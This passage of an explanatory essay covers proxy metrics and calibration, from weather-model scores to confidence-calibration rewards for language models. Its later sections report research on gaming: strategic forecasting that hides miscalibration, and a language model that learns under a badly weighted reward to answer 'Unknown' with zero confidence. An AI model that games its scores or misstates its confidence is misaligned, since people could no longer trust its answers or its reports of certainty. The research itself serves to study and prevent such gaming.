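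The team tested whether the ranking depended on the weights by trying five sets, including equal weights and sets that emphasised accuracy, extremes or stability. Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical, was 0.97. In the table, three parts account for nearly all the differences between models, which may explain why the weights mattered so little. Skill in extreme weather can change the composite by at most 0.005, and the team warns against reading much into differences below 0.02. All five sets of weights used the same six parts, so the test does not show that these were the right parts to include.

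Two parts of the composite score can rise because of faults in a forecast. Effective resolution depends on the smallest scale at which a forecast has at least half the real power, with no penalty for having too much. By day 15, FengWu had so much spurious power that it scored a perfect 1.0 for resolution, although its match with the real spectrum had fallen to 0.078. Its composite score rose from 0.382 at day 5 to 0.439 at day 15, but would have fallen to about 0.30 if its resolution score had not changed. Garg and colleagues point out this flaw themselves.

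Physical consistency measures how closely a forecast follows standard relationships between wind, pressure and temperature. The real atmosphere scores only about 0.55, and Garg and colleagues say that a much higher score would indicate overly constrained dynamics. The composite still rewards higher scores, and FengWu had the highest at day 5, at 0.667. Scoring the distance from 0.55 would remove this incentive.

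A Pareto front avoids choosing weights, but on the published day-5 scores it excludes only two of the ten models. Those are Atlas and AIFS-ENS, because FourCastNet 3 does at least as well as both on all six parts. FuXi remains because it beats FourCastNet 3 by 0.002 on extremes and 0.001 on physical consistency, even though it scores 0.020 on energy stability, compared with 0.913 for FourCastNet 3. FengWu remains only because of its physical consistency score. With this many measures, most models are slightly better than their rivals at something, so an evaluator also needs limits or a minimum margin.

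### The Kling–Gupta efficiency

Hydrologists have long judged models of river flow by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 minus the MSE divided by the variance of the observed flow. It ranks models of the same river exactly as MSE does, so it also favours forecasts that vary too little. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, separated the sources of error and combined them in a new way. Their Kling–Gupta efficiency is

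KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²],

where r is the correlation between predicted and observed flow, α is the ratio of their standard deviations and β is the ratio of their means. A perfect model scores 1. If the cautious and bold forecasters both have the right mean, the cautious one wins on Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, by 0.49 to 0.40, and the bold one wins on KGE, by 0.70 to 0.58.

Models with the same total can differ in important ways. A model scores 0.70 if its correlation is 0.7 and the other two parts are perfect. It also scores 0.70 if its only error is that its variability or its mean is 30% too low. In these last two cases the correlation is 1, so a user could correct the predictions completely by rescaling them and adding a constant, but no such correction can improve a correlation of 0.7.

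Some hydrologists therefore report the components of KGE as well as the total score. *Using Machine Learning to Discover Parsimonious and Physically-Interpretable Representations* (2024) and *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling of Catchment-Scale Precipitation-Storage-Runoff Dynamics* (2025) both do this, although they train their models on the total. For a given correlation and mean, training on KGE favours forecasts that vary as much as the real flow, and these forecasts exaggerate extremes. The 2024 study accepts that no single criterion is perfect and recommends training and testing on several.

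### Likes and retention at Spotify

Companies that test product changes often track some metrics they want to improve and others that must stay within acceptable bounds. The music service Spotify calls these "success metrics" and "guardrail metrics". Long-term retention is often the real goal, but it takes months to measure, so teams use faster proxies such as the number of songs users like.

In *When Proxy Metrics Break* (2026), Schultzberg, a data scientist at the company, reports that when teams designed features to raise a proxy, some changes raised it by 20% but barely moved the long-term metric. A bigger like button or an animation can get more likes without helping anyone find better music. The account gives no data and does not name the experiments, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.

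Guardrails may not catch this failure, because they detect harm, and a change that leaves retention flat does no measurable harm, though it wastes the team's time. A composite measure may not catch it either. Some companies estimate a customer's "lifetime value" from several short-term signals, and a team can raise the estimate by increasing just one. Schultzberg recommends tracking the signals separately and being suspicious if only one improves.

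Schultzberg also recommends using several dissimilar proxies and checking the long-term result directly. Spotify often releases a successful change to 90% of users and keeps the old version for the other 10% for several weeks. It can then compare retention in the two groups after, say, six weeks.

### Jobs people want and jobs they can get

A job recommendation is of little use to someone who does not want the job or cannot get it. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) tested ways of combining these two criteria in field experiments with the French public employment service in March 2022 and June 2023.

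The study started with two rankings of job vacancies. One used a neural network trained on past hires to predict hiring. The other used a weighted sum of how well a vacancy matched a person's profile and stated search criteria, with about two thirds of the weight on occupation and skills. The lowest wage a person would accept had a weight of only 0.066, so a job that paid too little could still rank near the top. The rankings had little in common. On average, the top job by predicted hiring ranked 2,027th on preferences, and the top job by preferences ranked 4,403rd on predicted hiring.

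In the first experiment, 18,947 job seekers each received ten recommendations. Some lists ranked vacancies only by predicted hiring or only by preference. Others kept the top quarter, half or three quarters of a pool of vacancies by predicted hiring, then ranked those by preference. Keeping the top half produced the highest user ratings and the most clicks, about 15% more clicks than ranking by preference alone. Predicted hiring alone did nearly as well on clicks, so the experiment is stronger evidence against using preference alone than for this way of combining the two.

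For the second experiment, with 30,973 participants, the team built a model that predicted hires from more information, including how well each job matched the person's preferences and how likely they were to apply. Its recommendations drew about twice as many applications as those from the preference ranking. A model that predicted only applications did about as well. The effect on hires is much less certain. The preference ranking led to 0.42 hires per 1,000 recommendations. Only one alternative showed a sign of improvement, which was to keep the top half of vacancies according to the new model and order them by preference. It led to about three times as many hires, but that result was significant only at the 10% level.

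Bied and colleagues also derived a formula for the value of a recommendation. When people apply for few of the jobs they see, it is approximately the probability that they apply multiplied by their chance of being hired if they do. Because the two are multiplied, a high score on one cannot make up for a zero on the other. Suppose one job scores 1 on appeal and 0 on the chance of being hired, and another scores 0.4 on both. An equally weighted average ranks the first job higher, by 0.5 to 0.4, while the product ranks the second higher, by 0.16 to 0.

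By this formula, the new model's lists were close to the best possible. But the formula is also a proxy. It depends on assumptions about how people decide to apply, and the team estimated its inputs from applications and a small number of hires in the same experiment. It also leaves out competition between applicants, which could reduce everyone's chances if many people are sent to the same vacancy.

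### Shared blind spots and conflicting aims

Adding measures does not remove an error they all share. Suppose each measure equals the target plus two independent errors, each with a variance of 1. One error is the same in every measure, and the other is independent for each measure. A single measure has an error variance of 2. Averaging ten measures reduces it to 1.1, but no number of measures can reduce it below 1.

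The measures in WeatherBench 2 share a weakness, because they check learned models against ERA5, the reconstruction that most of those models train on. ERA5's rainfall sometimes differs greatly from rain gauge measurements. A model that reproduced those errors could do well on every rainfall score, and the errors would show up only in a comparison with independent observations. Starting from ERA5 also gives the models an advantage. Its estimate of the weather at midnight UTC uses observations from up to nine hours later, while an operational forecast can use observations from only about three hours later. Rasp and colleagues report that GraphCast's error varied by up to 5% depending on whether its starting estimate used the longer or shorter period of later observations.

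Some aims conflict even when the measures are sound. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers three objectives that each have a different best action in some cases. Any action is then wrong for at least two of them. If this happens in 10% of cases and a wrong action adds at least 0.3 to an objective's loss, the three average losses must add up to at least 0.06. Reweighting the objectives moves the loss between them but cannot remove it.

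It is harder to tell whether a conflict between measures is unavoidable in real data. Across the ten weather models, physical consistency had a correlation of −0.86 with how closely the forecasts matched the real power spectrum. Garg and colleagues leave open whether this is a fundamental trade-off or a limitation of current models. A loss function that also penalised physically inconsistent forecasts might improve both. Part of the correlation may also come from how consistency is scored, since smooth forecasts can score higher than the real atmosphere.

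### Measures kept out of training and selection

Developers usually test a model on data they did not use to train it. This shows whether the model has merely fitted its training examples, but it will not reveal a flaw in the training metric if the test uses the same metric. A *held-out measure* is one that developers have used neither to train a model nor to choose between versions. If the held-out measure gets worse while the proxy improves, this is evidence that the proxy has stopped tracking the target.

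Whether a measure is held out depends on the model. The power spectrum was a good independent check on weather models trained only on squared error. It is a weaker check on FourCastNet 3, whose loss function includes a spectral term, because the model's excellent spectral score is partly a result of being trained for it.

Held-out measures become less reliable as developers use them to make decisions. The best score in any comparison partly reflects luck, and the more models a company compares, the more the winner's score tends to overstate its quality. The 2024 river study chose among ten training runs by their KGE on a separate set of data. That was reasonable, but the winning score was no longer an unbiased estimate of the model's performance on new data.

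Developers can also make a measure less informative without formally selecting on it. Once they know which changes improve it, they can design for it, as the Spotify teams did with likes. Fresh data remove the luck from a winning score, but they do not help if a feature raises the measure without improving what it stands for. To detect that problem, developers need a different measure or direct observation of the target. Spotify's six-week comparison is closer to the target than a count of likes, but retention at six weeks is still a proxy for long-term retention. If teams release only the changes that pass this comparison, they are selecting on it too.

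## Calibration as a remedy and its limits

Calibration is an obvious second measure for a system that outputs probabilities. Developers can check it against outcomes and often repair it without retraining the system. But a calibrated forecast can contain almost no information, and optimising a calibration score can move the reported probabilities further from the system's best estimates.

### Measuring and repairing calibration

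To check calibration, an analyst groups forecasts with similar probabilities and compares each group's average forecast with how often the event happened. A *reliability diagram* plots the observed frequency against the average forecast, so a well-calibrated system produces points close to the diagonal. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between forecast and observed frequency, weighted by each group's share of forecasts.

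Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into two categories. It gives its chosen category a probability of 80% on half the pictures and 90% on the rest, but is right only 67% and 75% of the time, respectively. The gaps are 13 and 15 percentage points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.14. Overconfidence like this is common in neural networks, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that it can get worse even as the networks make fewer classification errors.

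The same study recommends *temperature scaling*. A network computes a raw score for each category and then converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number, T, before the conversion. Developers choose the T that makes the correct answers most probable on data they kept out of training. With two categories, T = 2 replaces the odds of each answer with their square root.

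| Stated probability | Odds | Odds after scaling | New probability | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 75% |

The calibration error falls from 0.14 to zero. The classifier still picks the same category for every picture, so its accuracy stays at 71%.

Adjusting a single number, T, can't correct a classifier that is overconfident on some pictures and underconfident on others to which it assigns the same probability. The correction also depends on new data resembling the data used to choose T. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which both accuracy and calibration worsened when the data changed.

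Forecasters can repair an ensemble in a similar way. Suppose the mean of a large temperature ensemble has no systematic bias, and its squared error has averaged 4, while the variance of the members around it has averaged only 1. The spread is then half as wide as it should be. Doubling each member's distance from the mean turns forecasts of 9, 10 and 11 degrees into 8, 10 and 12. This changes neither the mean forecast nor the ranking of days from most to least certain, even if that ranking is wrong.

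### Calibrated but uninformative forecasts

Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who always says 30% is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Another forecaster says 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.09.

Splitting the Brier score into three parts explains the difference. For each probability f that a forecaster uses, let w be the share of days with that forecast and o the frequency of rain on those days. Let b be the overall frequency of rain. The average score on those days is (f − o)² + o(1 − o), and averaging over all the forecasts gives

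Brier score = Σw(f − o)² − Σw(o − b)² + b(1 − b).

The terms are *reliability*, *resolution* and *uncertainty*. Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones, and uncertainty depends only on the weather.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
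| Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% on the wetter days, 10% on the rest | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 70% on the wetter days, 30% on the rest | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The forecaster who says 70% and 30% is badly calibrated but still much more useful than the one who always says 30%. Recalibration would replace 70% with 90% and 30% with 10%, which lowers the score to 0.09. Recalibration cannot improve the constant forecast, because that forecast is the same every day.

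This split supports the maxim of Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery that forecasts should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. When f = o for every forecast, the Brier score equals the average of f(1 − f), which falls as forecasts move towards 0% or 100%. The sharpest calibrated forecaster by this measure therefore has the best score.

### Gaming a calibration score

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts, but the usual calibration scores do not. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. Suppose a doctor knows the exact risk of each of 1,000 patients, and the risks are spread this way. If the doctor reports them honestly, no two forecasts are the same, so the expected calibration error (ECE) without bins compares each forecast with a single outcome,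 either 0 or 1, and averages about 0.48. Saying 50% for everyone gives an ECE of only about 0.01. The Brier score correctly ranks the honest forecasts higher, but only slightly, with a score of 0.241 against 0.250 for the constant forecast (lower is better).

Binning similar forecasts reduces the problem but does not remove it. Hartline and colleagues prove that, for the earlier calibration measures they consider, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes. If one group's forecasts are too high and another's too low, pooling the groups lets the errors cancel.

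Pooling forecasts also reduces the random error in the score. In a common version of the binned error, which squares the gaps, each occupied bin adds roughly the same amount of random error, however many forecasts it holds. Using one bin instead of ten therefore avoids about nine tenths of that error.

Their alternative splits the forecasts at a threshold, adds up the errors on each side, squares the two totals, and divides the sum of the squares by the square of the number of forecasts. The score is the average of this result over all possible thresholds. Because the variances of independent outcomes add up, chance contributes the same amount to the expected score however the forecasts are split, so pooling forecasts no longer improves it. On 100 random days from the rain example, the expected score is 0.0009 for the forecaster who says 90% or 10% and 0.0021 for the one who always says 30%.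 Both scores approach zero as the number of days grows, as they should for calibrated forecasts, so even this measure cannot replace a measure of accuracy.

Forecasters who see each outcome before making the next forecast have another way to cheat. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence that repeats every three days. Rain has a 50% chance on the first day, never falls on the second and always falls on the third. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. A strategic forecaster also starts with 50%. If it rains, they say 50% again on the second day, knowing that it will be dry. If it doesn't rain, they say 50% on the third day, knowing that it will be wet. It therefore rains on exactly half of the days with a 50% forecast. The expected results over 300 days are as follows:

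| Forecaster | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.013 | 0.083 |
| Strategic | 0 | 0.167 |

The strategic forecaster has perfect calibration but twice the Brier score. Haghtalab and colleagues found that several standard calibration measures reward this behaviour. They propose calculating the error on a random subset of the days. The forecaster doesn't know which past errors will count, so covering them up brings little benefit, and honesty is optimal to within a constant factor. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) found a different problem in measures based on the decisions people make with forecasts. These can reward a forecaster for hedging against future uncertainty.

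*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that when forecasts come one after another, no measure that distinguishes calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones can completely remove the incentive to forecast dishonestly. Suppose ten days each have a 50% chance of rain, and the next ten are certain to be wet. The first ten days will all be dry about 1 time in 1,000, which makes an honest forecaster look badly calibrated. The forecaster could then look calibrated again by continuing to say 50% on the wet days. But such opportunities can be extremely rare, and the paper constructs measures under which the possible gain from dishonesty shrinks almost exponentially with the number of forecasts.

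These results assume a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, which real forecasters do not. They still matter for training, because optimisation can produce uninformative forecasts that score well, even without any intent to deceive.

### Accuracy scores that reward guessing

Language models often give false answers confidently. One explanation, given in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), is that developers train and select models on tests that reward guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess can score higher than "I don't know" and never lower.

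OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Subtracting just 0.05 points per error would reverse the ranking.

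If a correct answer earns one point, an error loses L points and abstaining scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, for example, the threshold is 75%. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong date in a quiz matters less than a wrong weight limit for a lift. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, therefore propose telling the model the penalty as part of the question.

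They tested the idea on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a simple method to reduce errors. The model answered each question twice and declined to answer if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 for a wrong answer, a version of the method improved every model's score. With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining. Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

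Users cannot rely on a model's wording to identify its guesses. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that answers expressing doubt were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for other answers. But 75.3% of wrong answers, like most correct ones, expressed no doubt.

### Rewarding stated confidence

Developers can instead ask a model to state its confidence as a number and reward it for being right about that number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give 1 point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, honest confidence gives an expected reward of

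p − p(1 − p) = p².

Because p² rises with p, the model gains by finding the answer most likely to be correct, as well as by stating its confidence honestly.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about short passages, some of which lacked the necessary information. The combined reward reduced the calibration error to 0.03, from 0.37 with a reward for correctness alone, and accuracy hardly changed (62.1% instead of 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large. A separate classifier, trained to judge the answers of the model rewarded for correctness alone, did nearly as well, with errors of 0.07 and 0.24, but required running a second large model.

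Giving the Brier score too much weight in the reward can favour wrong answers. If its weight is k and the model's answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward for reporting p honestly is p − kp(1 − p). With k = 2, this is negative whenever p is below one half. The model can then earn a higher reward of 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong, such as "Unknown", and stating a confidence of 0. Rewarding the Brier score alone is worse, because a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 then scores at least as well as any answer that might be wrong.

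*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives a general condition for avoiding this. The confidence reward must be proper, and at the lowest possible confidence a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. For the Brier score, that means k can be at most 1. The team tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on questions with two passages removed at random. The hard questions were missing both passages needed to answer them.

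| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 0.551 |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.005 |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.041 |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 0.064 |
| Correctness and log score, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.024 |
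| Correctness and log score, weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 0.104 |
| "Overconfidence-4" | 62.5% | 41.9% | 20.7% | 0.022 |

The model with the lowest calibration error answered almost nothing correctly, because it had learned to fail and to predict that it would. With k = 2, the model gave up more on harder questions. Its accuracy fell by about 16% of its original level on the easy questions, 45% on the medium ones and 54% on the hard ones. The log score penalises confident errors more severely than the Brier score does, and at full weight it caused even more damage. At a weight of 0.19, it met the condition for every confidence level the model could state, and the damage disappeared. Overconfidence-4 also meets the condition. Although it penalises overconfidence slightly less than underconfidence, it produced the best calibration of any reward in the table that preserved accuracy.

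At the end of training with k = 2, the researchers recorded eight responses to each of three questions they had chosen. The model answered one question every time, with a confidence of 70 in seven responses and 60 in the other. It gave up on another every time, with a confidence of 0. On the third it gave up six times and answered twice, with confidences of 60 and 70. This pattern matches the theoretical threshold of 50%, although three hand-picked questions cannot show how confidence was distributed overall.

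The problem does not always appear. With k = 2, the same model's accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of maths problems but hardly changed on another. Gemma 4 E2B lost accuracy with k = 2 but not with the full-weight log score.

A reward that meets the condition can also reduce accuracy. With k = 1, Qwen3-4B gave up on 25% of the hard questions, compared with 6% when rewarded for correctness alone, and its accuracy on them fell from 21.3% to 18.9%. One likely reason is that p² is almost flat near zero. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to a correctness reward but only 0.0075 to p².

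Giving up is sometimes reasonable, since many users would prefer "Unknown" to a guess when the necessary passage is missing. Setting k = 2 in effect creates a 50% threshold for answering. The fault lies in the mismatch between the reward, which makes "Unknown" the best response, and the designer's decision to count it as a failure.

Tan and colleagues think some of the training runs failed simply because the model mistook the 100-point confidence scale for one that ended at 10. In these runs, average confidence settled near 10 and stayed there for hundreds of steps while accuracy improved. In one response, the model wrote that its answer came directly from one of the passages, then gave a confidence of 10 out of 100. When the researchers repeated the affected runs, the problem mostly did not return.

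*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the reward of Damani and colleagues by also using the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. All these rewards require correct labels. If a majority vote supplied the labels, the model would learn confidence calibrated to how often its answers match the vote rather than how often they are correct.

### Recommendations in proportion to a user's interests

In research on recommender systems, "calibration" instead means that a list of recommendations reflects a user's interests in the right proportions. Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix, proposed this goal in 2018, using the example of a user who watches romance films 70% of the time and action films 30% of the time. A system that picks the films with the highest predicted scores may recommend only romance. *Ordered Submodularity and its Applications to Diversifying Recommendations* (2022) describes this as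 major interests "crowding out" minor ones.

Steck's method uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the genre proportions in the user's history with those in the list. It blends 1% of the historical proportions into those of the list, so that a missing genre does not make the divergence infinite. In the example, the divergence is 1.13 for a list with only romance films, 0.03 for a list of ten with eight romance films, and zero for a list of ten with seven. The system builds the list one film at a time, choosing whichever film gives the best balance between high predicted scores and low divergence.

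Matching a list's genre proportions to a user's preferences can seem to reduce accuracy. Suppose that on any evening the user wants romance with probability 0.7 and action with probability 0.3. A list of ten romance films contains seven suitable films on average, while a list of seven romance and three action films contains only 5.8. But the all-romance list has nothing suitable on 30% of evenings, while the mixed list always has something.

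*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) shows that proportional lists can be optimal if the user will watch only one film. In its example, the user wants romance with probability 0.7 and action with probability 0.3. Films in the wrong genre are worth nothing that evening, and the values of the others follow an exponential distribution. Adding an nth film from a genre then raises the expected value of the best one in proportion to the genre's probability divided by n. The seventh romance film (0.7/7) and the third action film (0.3/3) add the same amount. An eighth romance film or a fourth action film would add less, so the best list of ten has seven romance films and three action films. The apparent loss of accuracy came from counting all the suitable films when the user needed only one. The exact proportions depend on the assumed distribution of values.

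Later work has produced many variants. *Introducing a Framework and a Decision Protocol to Calibrate Recommender Systems* (2022) implemented 1,092 calibrated systems to compare designs across types of content. The survey *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) reports that most studies still rely on Steck's original formulation. *Understanding Distribution Structure on Calibrated Recommendation Systems* (2025) notes that the approach works with any category or tag, not only genres.

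A list can match a user's genres perfectly and still contain bad films, just as a constant forecast of 30% can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing one day from another. Steck's method therefore keeps the predicted scores alongside the genre proportions. The proportions come from past viewing, which depends partly on what the platform recommended. If the platform rarely offered a user documentaries, a calibrated list will also contain few of them.
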